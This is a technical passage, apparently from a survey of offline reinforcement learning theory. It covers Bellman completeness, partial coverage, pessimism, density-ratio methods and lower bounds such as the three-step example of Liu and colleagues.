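Take any linear function for step $h+1$, and let $v$ be its value in the special state $g_{h+1}$. Jumping from an ordinary state earns nothing and leads to $g_{h+1}$, so the Bellman update gives every jump the value $v$. The feature vector of $g_h$ is $1/\sqrt m$ times the sum of the $m = d/2$ jump vectors. A linear function that equals $v$ at every jump must therefore equal $\sqrt m\,v$ at $g_h$. But the update at $g_h$ is $R+v$, where $R$ is the reward there. The update is linear only if

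$$R + v = v\sqrt{d/2}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad v = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d/2}-1} = b\,m^{(H-h)/2}.$$

This is the true value of $g_{h+1}$. In world 1 with $d=8$ and $H=20$, the reward in $g_1$ is 0.5:

| Candidate value of $g_2$ | Update at $g_1$ | Value linearity requires at $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 (true) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Both actions in a special state have the same effect, so the policy does not matter and policy completeness fails as well. The violation is also large, because at steps where $R$ is close to 0, the update of a function with $v=1$ differs from every linear function by at least about 1/3 at some state-action pair.

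None of this shows in the data, because the recorded pairs have $d$ orthonormal feature vectors, so some linear function matches any update on them exactly. We could restore completeness by giving the special state its own coordinate, but the data would then not cover that coordinate, and the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix would be 0.

### How one extra function breaks completeness

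Bellman completeness is fragile, as a small example shows. In the earlier problem, state A leads to U or W with equal probability, and only W gives a reward, which is 1. Suppose a class contains two functions, the correct one with values $(0.5, 0, 1)$ in A, U and W, and a wrong one with values $(0.5, 0.25, 0.75)$. The Bellman update of either function is the correct one, so the class is complete.

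Adding the function $(0.5, 0.4, 1)$ to the class breaks completeness, because its update, $(0.7, 0, 1)$, is not in the class. Realizability still holds. Adding $(0.7, 0, 1)$ as well restores completeness.

Someone who knew the MDP could make any function class Bellman complete this way, one step of the horizon at a time. Jiang and Xie point out that knowing a family of candidate MDPs is enough, which was the obstacle to proving the conjecture.

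Without such knowledge, the learner cannot tell whether a richer class will help or hurt, and Jiang and Xie give this as one reason why choosing a model offline is difficult.

Completeness also makes it possible to remove the bias of Bellman error minimisation, which prefers the wrong function in this example. Antos, Szepesvári and Munos proposed the correction in 2008. For each candidate $f$, the learner keeps the targets computed from $f$ fixed, finds the function in the class that fits them best, and subtracts the error of that fit:

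| Candidate | Mean squared difference | Best fit to the same targets | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| wrong | 0.0625 | 0.03125 | 0.03125 |

The remainder equals the true mean squared Bellman error because the class contains the update. Chen and Jiang prove the same kind of guarantee for this *minimax* method as for FQI. They also show that if FQI converges, its limit solves the minimax problem, although FQI may oscillate instead of converging.

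### Which MDPs guarantee completeness

The best-known example is the linear MDP, whose rewards and transition probabilities have the form $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r$ and $P(s'|s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$. For any function $f$ at all,

$$(\mathcal Tf)(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\theta_r + \gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big),$$

which is linear in $\phi(s,a)$. This is more than completeness asks for, since $f$ does not have to be linear. If the learner knows only a set of feature maps that contains the right one, the union of their linear classes is still complete, as Jiang and Xie note.

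For classes that are constant on groups of states, Chen and Jiang show that completeness is equivalent to an older condition called *bisimulation*. For each action, states in the same group must give the same reward and have the same probability of moving to each group. States with equal values can fail this condition. For example, the middle states of the hidden subset all have the same value, but some lead to X and others to Z, so any class that merges them is incomplete.

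*The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) compares these conditions for linear classes. If every state has at least two different feature vectors, policy completeness holds for all policies exactly when the MDP is a linear MDP. Completeness with the maximum over actions is weaker, and it neither implies all-policy realizability nor follows from it. The small MDP with states U and W from the online setting shows that it does not follow, since all the Q-functions there are linear but the update of the zero function is not.

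Completeness implies policy completeness for every policy that is greedy for some linear function. For every parameter $\theta$ of a linear function at the next step, completeness makes the average of $\max_{a'}\phi(s',a')^\top\theta$ linear in $\phi(s,a)$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ shows that the average next feature vector under the greedy policy is also linear in $\phi(s,a)$, which is what evaluating that policy requires.

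### Completeness that fails in proportion

When the updates can fall slightly outside the class, the usual analyses measure the gap by the *inherent Bellman error* $\mathcal I$, the largest distance, over all $f$ in the class, from $\mathcal Tf$ to the nearest function in the class. The FQI bound of Chen and Jiang has an extra term $2\sqrt C\,\mathcal I/(1-\gamma)^2$, which does not shrink with more data. With $C=20$ and $\gamma=0.9$, this term is about $894\,\mathcal I$, so an inherent error of 0.1% of $V_{\max}$ adds about $0.89\,V_{\max}$ to the bound and makes the guarantee almost empty.

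That bound is pessimistic if $Q^*$ lies in the class. $Q^*$ is its own update, so nothing is lost there, and near $Q^*$ the loss may be small. Zanette (2022), in *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, therefore measures the violation relative to the Bellman error itself:

$$\beta = \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \inf_{g\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{\|g-\mathcal Tf\|_\mu}{\|f-\mathcal Tf\|_\mu}.$$

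Under completeness $\beta$ is 0. It is never more than 1, because the learner can always take $g=f$. If the class contains the target policy's Q-function, the minimax method estimates the policy's value with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\beta}\,\sqrt{\frac{C\ln(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}},$$

up to constant factors. Here $C$ is the largest ratio, over the class, between the mean squared Bellman error under the target policy and under the data. The bound has no floor, so incompleteness costs only more data. For $\beta=0.7$, the learner needs about 11 times as many records as under completeness, and for $\beta=0.99$ it needs 10,000 times as many. The same argument covers policy finding, with the optimal Bellman update in place of the policy's.

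The minimax method subtracts at most a fraction $\beta^2$ of a candidate's mean squared Bellman error. At least a fraction $1-\beta^2$ remains, so enough data will show when a candidate is wrong.

In the two-state example of Perdomo and colleagues, LSTD succeeds and FQI diverges. A short calculation gives $\beta\approx0.62$ for this example, so incompleteness raises the error bound by a factor of only 2.6. The bound covers LSTD, the minimax method for linear classes. Zanette's bound applies to FQI only when FQI converges, which $\beta<1$ does not guarantee. For the one data mixture where LSTD also fails, $\beta$ is exactly 1 because every candidate is the best fit to its own update.

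### Completeness that fails by a fixed amount

Golowich and Moitra assume only that the Bellman update of every bounded linear function is within about $\varepsilon$ of a linear function at every state-action pair, so no Q-function has to be exactly linear. If the data cover the whole feature space, value iteration loses at most $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial in $d$ and $H$. The loss is also linear in $\varepsilon$ for learners that collect their own data.

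If the data cover only the policy the learner wants to match, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves a loss of order $\sqrt\varepsilon + 1/\sqrt n$, again up to polynomial factors and a coverage constant. For $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the square root is 0.01, a hundred times larger than $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can improve on the square root, even in problems with only two steps, two features and four actions.

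A simplified version with two actions conveys the difficulty. The reward at the second step is $\phi^\top\theta$ with $\theta=(1,1)$ or $(-1,1)$. The data reveal only the second entry of $\theta$. The learner reaches one of two states and does not know in advance which:

| State | Features of action 0 | Features of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $(1,\ 1-\varepsilon/2)$ | $(-1,\ 1+\varepsilon/2)$ |
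| $x'$ | $(1,\ 1+\varepsilon/2)$ | $(-1,\ 1-\varepsilon/2)$ |

Choosing between the actions at random gives an average reward of 1 whatever $\theta$ is. A learner that maximises the part it knows takes action 1 in $x$ to gain $\varepsilon$, so a tiny change in the features changes its action completely. If $\theta=(1,1)$, it receives only $\varepsilon/2$, almost 1 less than the average from choosing at random.

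Adding noise to the policy prevents this. The algorithm draws a random parameter near its estimate, with standard deviation $\sigma$, and acts greedily with respect to it. The update under such a policy is linear up to an error of order $\varepsilon/\sigma$, but the noise reduces the reward by about $\sigma$ in states where the known part of the reward matters. The sum $\sigma+\varepsilon/\sigma$ is smallest at $\sigma=\sqrt\varepsilon$. The full lower bound adds a chain of intermediate states, each differing from the next by about $\varepsilon$, so that a policy cannot be random at one end and greedy at the other. The comparison policy in this construction is not optimal. Golowich and Moitra leave open whether the loss becomes linear in $\varepsilon$ when the comparison policy is optimal.

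The three bounds measure incompleteness in different ways:

| | Measure of incompleteness | Is $Q^*$ or $Q^\pi$ exactly in the class? | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang | largest distance on the data | not required | adds a term proportional to $\mathcal I$ |
| Zanette | largest fraction of the Bellman error | yes | multiplies the error by $1/(1-\beta)$ |
| Golowich and Moitra | largest distance at any pair | not required | adds a term proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$ |

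### Is completeness necessary or an artefact of the proofs?

Several results suggest that completeness is convenient but not necessary. The term in $\mathcal I$ is an artifact of the analysis whenever $\beta<1$ and the class contains the true function. BVFT does not need completeness if push-forward concentrability holds, and neither does Bellman error minimisation if transitions are deterministic. For linear classes, FQI works under stability, which is a weaker condition than completeness.

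Results from 2025 and 2026 replace completeness with other requirements. Occupancy weighting requires accurate weights, and the linear methods for trajectory data require complete episodes and all-policy realizability. The 2026 analysis of LSTD by Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues uses a coverage parameter that accounts for how the features evolve. Jiang and Xie wrote in 2025 that the nature of the completeness assumption was still debated.

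The main support for the opposing case is Foster and colleagues' theorem that realizability and concentrability together are not enough. Zanette takes it to mean that completeness is crucial even for learners with unlimited computing power. The hidden-subset calculation supports a narrower reading. In a low MDP, the wrong candidate $f_2$ gives every middle state the value 1/2, while its update gives 1/4 to planted states and 3/4 to unplanted ones. These average to 1/2, so $f_2$ is closer to its own update than $f_1$ is, and $\beta=1$. The construction therefore rules out learning when completeness fails in the most extreme way, but does not cover $\beta=0.9$.

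If we apply the definitions to each step of the coin-flip instance, $\beta$ is 0, because linear functions fit every update on the recorded pairs. Zanette suggests that the known lower bounds have $\beta$ close to 1, but in this instance the difficulty comes from a large $C$. A small error in the last-step jump values can be consistent with all earlier records, yet when $d=8$ and $H=20$ it produces a Bellman error in $g_1$ that is $2^{19}$ times as large. The ratio of mean squares is then at least $4^{19}$, or about 270 billion. The same class would not cause this problem with data from the special states.

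Neither lower bound shows that completeness is necessary. Chen and Jiang had warned in 2019 that a proof of their conjecture would show only that realizability needs some additional condition, of which completeness is one candidate. Completeness also cannot replace coverage, as their tree with a single best final state shows. The $\beta$ bound leaves computation unsettled. The minimax problem has a closed-form solution for linear classes, but for neural networks there is no guarantee that a learner can solve it efficiently, and the iterative methods used in practice may not converge.

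## What if the data cover only what the optimal policy does?

Fitted Q-iteration succeeds under completeness and concentrability, but concentrability fails for data such as a hospital's records, which omit treatments that its doctors considered unwise. *Single-policy coverage*, also called partial coverage, bounds the ratio for the optimal policy alone:

$$\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^* \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

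where $d^{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits. If one episode in ten comes from an optimal policy, $C^*$ is at most 10, whatever the other nine contain. This is true even in a binary tree with 30 steps, where concentrability is about a billion at best.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Data of this kind can mislead a learner that treats all its estimates as equally reliable. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a one-step problem. Action 1 has an average reward of 1 and action 2 has an average reward of 0, both with normal noise of variance 1. The data contain many records of action 1 and one record of action 2. A learner that picks the action with the higher recorded average chooses action 2 whenever that one reward exceeds about 1, which happens 16% of the time. More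 records of action 1 don't help, even though $C^*$ is almost exactly 1.

The remedy is *pessimism*, which means assigning each option the lowest value that fits the data and choosing the option whose assigned value is highest. In the one-step problem, the learner subtracts $\sqrt{2\ln(4A/\delta)/N_a}$ from the average reward of action $a$, where $N_a$ is the number of records of that action and $A$ is the number of actions. With 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, it subtracts 0.03 for action 1 and 3.2 for action 2. The learner now chooses action 2 only if that action's single reward exceeds about 4.2, which happens in about one in 60,000 datasets.

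Pessimism works because the true reward of the chosen action is at least its lower bound, which is at least the lower bound of the best action. The loss is therefore at most the gap between the best action's true reward and its lower bound, so only that action needs many records. With $N$ records, the loss is at most $4\sqrt{C^*\ln(4A/\delta)/N}$, where $1/C^*$ is the share of records that use the best action.

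The same idea works for longer problems with few states. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and runs value iteration on them, subtracting a penalty from each update that shrinks with the number of records for that state and action. With $S$ states, it finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best from about

$$\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}$$

records, and no method can do better by more than logarithmic factors. For 1,000 states, 50 actions, $C^*=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=1$ (a tenth of the largest possible value), this is 2 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. The table of transition probabilities has 50 million entries, so the learner can find a good policy without knowing most of the MDP.

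### Pessimism with a function class

When there are too many states to count the records for each one, the learner must get pessimistic value estimates from its function class. Jiang and Xie first consider estimating the value of each candidate policy and subtracting an error bar. The width of the bar would have to depend on how well the data cover that policy, but the learner does not know this because coverage depends on the unknown transitions.

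Xie and colleagues solved this problem in 2021 with *Bellman-consistent pessimism*:

1. For each candidate policy $\pi$, keep the functions in the class whose Bellman error for $\pi$ is small on the data, as measured by the minimax method.
2. Score $\pi$ by the lowest starting value that any of these functions gives it.
3. Output the policy with the highest score.

If the class contains $Q^\pi$, that function passes the test in step 1 with high probability, so the score does not exceed the true value of $\pi$. As in the one-step problem, the loss is then at most the amount by which the learner underrates the optimal policy. Coverage of the optimal policy and policy completeness for that policy keep this amount small. With $n$ records and a set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the loss is at most a constant times

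$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C^*\ln(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With a million functions, a million policies, $C^*=2$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 600,000 records are enough for a loss of $0.1\,V_{\max}$, ignoring constants. The guarantee also holds against any other candidate policy that the data cover, which is useful when the data don't cover the optimal policy.

This approach requires the class to contain the Q-function of every candidate policy. It also requires going through all policies one by one, which is infeasible. Xie and colleagues therefore gave a second algorithm, which alternates between finding the most pessimistic function for the current policy and shifting probability towards the actions to which this function assigns high values. It is efficient for linear classes but needs completeness for every policy it might produce. With neural networks,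 it is hard to find the most pessimistic function reliably.

### Estimating density ratios

Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, avoid the Q-functions of other policies by searching for visiting frequencies directly. An MDP can be written as a linear programme. The unknowns are the frequencies $d(s,a)$, the objective is the average reward under them, and the constraints require that episodes enter each state exactly as often as $d$ specifies. Each constraint has a multiplier $v(s)$ that penalizes violations, and the optimal multipliers are the optimal state values.

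The learner cannot compute the constraints without the transition probabilities. But if it writes $d$ as the density ratio $w$ times the data distribution, the problem becomes a search for the $w$ that maximises and the $v$ that minimises

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb E_{\text{start}}[v(s)] + \mathbb E_\mu\big[w(s,a)\,(r+\gamma v(s')-v(s))\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb E_\mu\big[f(w(s,a))\big].$$

The learner can estimate every term from start states and records. No term squares the value of the recorded next state, so random transitions don't cause the bias that misleads Bellman error minimisation. This is the primal-dual method, with $w$ as the primal variable and $v$ as the dual. To get the final policy, the learner multiplies the data policy's action probabilities by $w$ and rescales them to sum to 1.

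The last term is a regulariser that favours policies close to the data, with a strongly convex function $f$ and a small weight $\alpha$. Zhan and colleagues show why it is needed with a problem in which two first actions are equally good. Left leads to state B, which is worth 1. Right leads to state C, where one of two actions gives 1 and the other gives 0. The data contain both first actions and state B but nothing from C.

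All three states have an optimal value of 1, so suppose that $v = 1$ is the only candidate for $v$. One candidate ratio $w$ corresponds to going left and visiting B, and the other to going right and visiting B. The second is impossible, because right never leads to B. However, $v$ is the same at B and C, so the objective does not penalise this violation, and without the regulariser the two ratios tie even with unlimited data. A learner that picks the second goes right, has to guess in C and loses 0.5 on average. With the regulariser, the objective is strongly concave in $w$, so two different ratios cannot both maximise it.

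A polynomial number of records is then enough if the data cover the regularised optimal policy and the learner's two classes contain that policy's density ratio and value function. Without the regulariser, the guarantee requires, among other things, that the data cover every state that any policy visits.

This does not contradict the hidden-subset theorem. In the theorem's high MDPs, the optimal policy enters, so its density ratio is zero on unplanted states and positive on planted ones. The class of ratios must therefore contain a separate function for each possible subset. With 1,000 middle states, the logarithm of the class's size is about 560, and this logarithm grows in proportion to the number of states.

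### Four candidate functions and a safe action

Bellman-consistent pessimism requires realizability of the Q-functions of all candidate policies, and the primal-dual method requires realizability of a density ratio. When the data cover every policy, fitted Q-iteration needs only $Q^*$-realizability and completeness. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) proved in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that these two assumptions are not enough under single-policy coverage.

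Their example has three steps. The start state offers the actions $u$ and $v$. One of them, the better one, pays 1 with probability $1/2+\Delta$ and leads to a random state of group B. The other pays 1 with probability $1/2$ and leads to a random state of group A. Each group has $m$ states, with a single action that pays nothing and leads to the final state $s_A$ or $s_B$, depending on the group. The final states have three actions, and their rewards depend on which of two versions of the MDP is the real one:

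| Final state | Version | $x$ | $y$ | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_A$ | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| $s_A$ | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| $s_B$ | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 |
| $s_B$ | 2 | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The learner doesn't know which first action is better, which version is real, or which states belong to which group. The optimal policy takes the better first action and then $z$, earning a total of $3/2+\Delta$. The data policy chooses between $u$ and $v$ at random and always ends with $z$, so $C^* = 2$.

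The class needs only four functions. Each combines one of two first-step functions with one of two last-step functions, and all four give every middle state the value 1. This value is correct because the best final action is worth 1 in both $s_A$ and $s_B$. The class is also complete, because both last-step functions have a maximum of 1 in each final state. Their Bellman update therefore gives 1 to every middle state, and one more update gives one of the two first-step functions.

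The data never include $x$ or $y$. In $s_A$, one of them is worth 1 and the other −2, so choosing between them blindly gives −0.5 on average. The learner does better with $z$, which is worth 0 in $s_A$ and 1 in $s_B$. If it takes $z$, a wrong first action loses $1+\Delta$, so guessing the first action at random loses half of that on average.

There are two ways to find the better first action. The learner can compare the recorded rewards of $u$ and $v$, which takes on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ records. Or, as with the hidden subset, it can wait for the same middle state to turn up in records of both steps, which takes about $\sqrt m$ records. Liu and colleagues prove that, with $n$ records of each step and $m \ge 4n^2$, the average loss is at least

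$$\frac12\Big(1 - \frac{6n^2}{m} - 4\sqrt n\,\Delta\Big).$$

With $10^{30}$ middle states and $\Delta = 10^{-9}$, a learner with 100 trillion records of each step still loses at least 0.42. To get the general bound, they place the example behind a new start state that leads to it in only a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of episodes. A loss of at most $\varepsilon$ then requires at least a constant times

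$$\frac1\varepsilon\min\Big\{\sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

single transitions.

In ordinary one-step problems, a learner that can't distinguish two actions whose values differ by $\Delta$ loses only $\Delta$ by choosing the wrong one. Here it loses about 1, because the two actions are nearly equal only if the learner knows how to act afterwards. One record of $x$ from either final state would remove the difficulty, since its reward identifies the version. The learner could then collect 1 in both final states, so choosing the wrong first action would lose at most $\Delta$.

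### Complete episodes

A complete episode would immediately show whether $u$ leads to $s_A$ or $s_B$. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues repeat the middle step many times and include an action that replaces the state with a random one from either group, as Jia and colleagues did for policy evaluation. This action has reward −2, so the optimal policy never uses it. The data policy uses it half the time, which raises $C^*$, but to no more than 4.

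With 50 steps, only one episode in 70 trillion avoids the replacement action throughout and still links the first action to the final state. The learner therefore needs at least

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon\,\mathrm{poly}(H)}\min\Big\{2^H,\ \sqrt S,\ \frac1{\Delta^2}\Big\}$$

episodes, up to a constant, where $\mathrm{poly}(H)$ is a polynomial in the horizon. The bound is exponential in the horizon only if the number of states is exponentially large and $\Delta$ exponentially small. At 50 steps, for instance, the three terms are equal when there are about $10^{30}$ states and $\Delta$ is about $3\times10^{-8}$.

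### Estimating values and deciding safely

In the three-step example, the learner knows the values almost perfectly along the optimal path. All four functions are exact at the middle states and at $z$, but a wrong one is off by $\Delta$ at the first step. The difficulty is choosing actions while several functions remain possible. Liu and colleagues therefore split the loss into two parts.

The learner first uses the data to find a confidence set, the functions in the class that could still be $Q^*$. The *estimation error* $D$ is the largest squared average Bellman error of any of these functions along the path of the optimal policy. In the example, $D$ is $\Delta^2$. The *decision complexity* measures how badly the best possible choice can turn out when any MDP whose $Q^*$ lies in the confidence set may be the real one:

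$$\min_\rho\max_M\Big(J_M(\pi_M) - \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\rho}[J_M(\pi)] - \lambda\max_f D^{\pi_M}(f\,\|\,M)\Big).$$

Here $\rho$ is a random choice of policy, $M$ a possible MDP, $\pi_M$ its optimal policy and $J_M(\pi)$ the value of $\pi$ in $M$. The last term is the estimation error that the confidence set would have if $M$ were the real MDP, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$. Subtracting it lets the learner worry less about MDPs that are probably not the real one. The data cover the real optimal policy, so the functions that remain should be nearly right along its path, and an MDP for which they are far off is implausible. If the learner picks the $\rho$ that minimises this expression, then

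$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \text{decision complexity} + \lambda D.$$

If the best action in every state beats the others by at least $\Delta$, the decision complexity is at most $H^2/(2\lambda\Delta^2)+\lambda D$. With the best choice of $\lambda$, the loss is then at most $2H\sqrt D/\Delta$. In the three-step example this bound is $2H$, which guarantees nothing. Pessimism can succeed only once $D$ is well below $\Delta^2$.

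A large gap does not help if the estimation error is large. Liu and colleagues show this by turning Jia and colleagues' evaluation problem into a policy-finding problem. They subtract 10 from every reward for waiting, which makes the target policy optimal and its Q-function $Q^*$. Then they add an exit worth the average of the policy's two possible values. The class still has two functions, the data come from one policy, and concentrability is of order $H^3$. The gap is large everywhere except at the exit, where it shrinks no faster than $1/H$. A learner given single transitions still needs exponentially many.

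### Two kinds of pessimism

The same framework shows that some pessimistic methods choose badly even when a safe choice exists. Suppose there is one state with two actions, and two candidate functions remain:

| Real function | Value of $x$ | Value of $y$ | Loss from choosing $x$ | Loss from choosing $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| candidate 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0 |

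*Policy-centred* pessimism compares the worst-case value of each action, which is 0.49 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, and chooses $x$. *Value-centred* pessimism picks the candidate with the lowest optimal value, which is candidate 2, and takes the best action under that candidate, which is $y$. Choosing $y$ risks a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 0.02.

Methods based on $Q^*$ are usually value-centred because a candidate for $Q^*$ gives the value of its own best policy but not the multi-step value of other policies. Minimising the decision complexity avoids this limitation by considering all MDPs that fit the candidates.

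The best compromise may also be an action that is not optimal under any candidate. Suppose that one candidate assigns 1 to $x$ and 0 to $y$, the other assigns 0 to $x$ and 1 to $y$, and both assign 0.99 to a third action. The third action loses 0.01 whichever candidate is correct. A value-centred method can only choose $x$ or $y$, so it may lose 1.

### Conditions that restore learning

Liu and colleagues give three conditions that keep the decision complexity under control and three that keep the estimation error small. Any condition from one set works with any from the other:

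| Condition | Part it controls | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | decision | the best action is better than the others by at least $\Delta$ in every state |
| Curved decision boundary | decision | $Q^*$ is linear, and moving away from the best action's features costs at least a fixed power of the distance |
| Regularised objective | decision | the reward includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy |
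| Bellman completeness | estimation | a class that contains the update of every candidate |
| Density-ratio realizability | estimation | a class that contains the density ratio of the optimal policy |
| Low Bellman rank | estimation | average Bellman errors depend on the policy through only $d$ numbers, plus special data |

Seven of the nine combinations are new. Chen and Jiang had already covered the combination of a gap and density ratios in 2022. The loss of their value-centred method depends on the gap of the function it picks, which may be much smaller than the gap of $Q^*$ unless the learner knows the true gap or can play additional episodes. The method of Liu and colleagues works without knowledge of the true gap or additional episodes, but if the learner fixes $\lambda$ in advance, the loss bound grows like $1/\Delta^2$ instead of $1/\Delta$.

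The second condition is meant for continuous actions, where there is usually no gap because some other action is always almost as good as the best. Suppose the actions' feature vectors fill a ball. Then an action whose features are at distance $t$ from the best action's loses at least a constant times $t^2$. If the estimation error falls like $1/n$, the guarantee of Liu and colleagues requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ records in this case, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for a fixed gap.

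Low Bellman rank is a standard assumption for online learning, but it is not enough with ordinary offline data. Each data item must consist of two independent transitions from the same randomly drawn policy, so that the product of their Bellman errors is an unbiased estimate of the squared average error. The data policies must also cover the $d$ numbers that describe the optimal policy. Without either requirement, the number of samples can be exponential in the modified problem of Jia and colleagues.

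### Regularised objectives and faster rates

In 2023, Uehara and colleagues studied a regularised objective combined with a condition similar to density-ratio realizability. Their method, a form of *soft Q-learning*, penalises the learner in proportion to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its action probabilities and those of a reference policy. The number of records it needs grows like $1/\varepsilon^4$, and Liu and colleagues improve this to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

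The two rates are for different losses. The regularised objective is flat near its maximum, so a policy whose action probabilities are off by $\eta$ loses only about $\eta^2$. The data determine the policy to within about $\eta = n^{-1/4}$, so the regularised loss is of order $n^{-1/2}$. The plain reward is not flat there, so its loss is of order $\eta$. For a million records, the two losses are about 0.001 and 0.03, ignoring constants. Uehara and colleagues bound the loss in plain reward, and for that loss Liu and colleagues also get only $n^{-1/4}$. The other improvements by Liu and colleagues apply to both losses. Their bound no longer grows polynomially with the number of actions, and the data don't have to come from the reference policy.

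With a penalty weight of $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 steps, the constant factor in front of $\sqrt D$ is about 190 million, and it grows without limit as $\alpha$ goes to zero.

The analysis also covers Conservative Q-Learning, a widely used offline method. The method penalises functions that rate the best available actions much higher than the recorded ones, and adds a term for the Bellman error. Earlier guarantees covered only small tabular problems. Liu and colleagues prove that it needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ records under single-policy coverage, given a regularised objective, completeness and single transitions from a real policy.

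### Why the positive results do not apply to the three-step example

Each positive result makes an assumption that the three-step example violates:

| Result | Added assumption | How the example violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted Q-iteration | the data cover every policy | no record shows $x$ or $y$ |
| Pessimistic value iteration | few states | the groups can be arbitrarily large |
| Xie and colleagues (2021) | the class contains every candidate policy's Q-function | if the policy always takes $z$, group A is worth 0 and group B is worth 1 |
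| Golowich and Moitra | completeness for all linear functions | averaging the two last-step functions gives an update of 0 on group A and 1 on group B |
| Zhan and colleagues | density ratio of the regularised optimal policy | the ratio has to separate the groups |
| Chen and Jiang (2022) | density ratio and a value gap | the ratio has to separate the groups, and the gap is $\Delta$ |
| Uehara and colleagues | regularised $Q^*$ | with a strong penalty for departing from $z$, the groups have different values |

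Except for the gap, the assumptions in the last five rows fail for the same reason. The class would have to contain functions that give the two groups different values, and because the learner does not know the groups, the class needs a separate function for every way of dividing $2m$ states into two halves. The logarithm of the number of divisions is about $1.4\,m$, so a sample bound that grows with the logarithm of the class size also grows with the number of states. Pessimism with a class of candidate MDPs needs only single-policy coverage, but it has the same problem because this family contains at least one MDP for every division.

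A value gap also helps the learner match only the optimal policy, so it helps less than the regularised and pessimistic results might suggest. Bellman-consistent pessimism can match any policy that the data cover. Liu and colleagues show that with $Q^*$-realizability, matching every covered policy is impossible in general, even with a large gap. They change the example so that $u$ always gives 0.1 more reward than $v$ on average, whichever group it leads to. The learner can easily tell that $u$ gives more reward, but not which action leads to $s_B$. To match the policy that goes there and takes $z$, it again needs a number of records that grows with the number of states.
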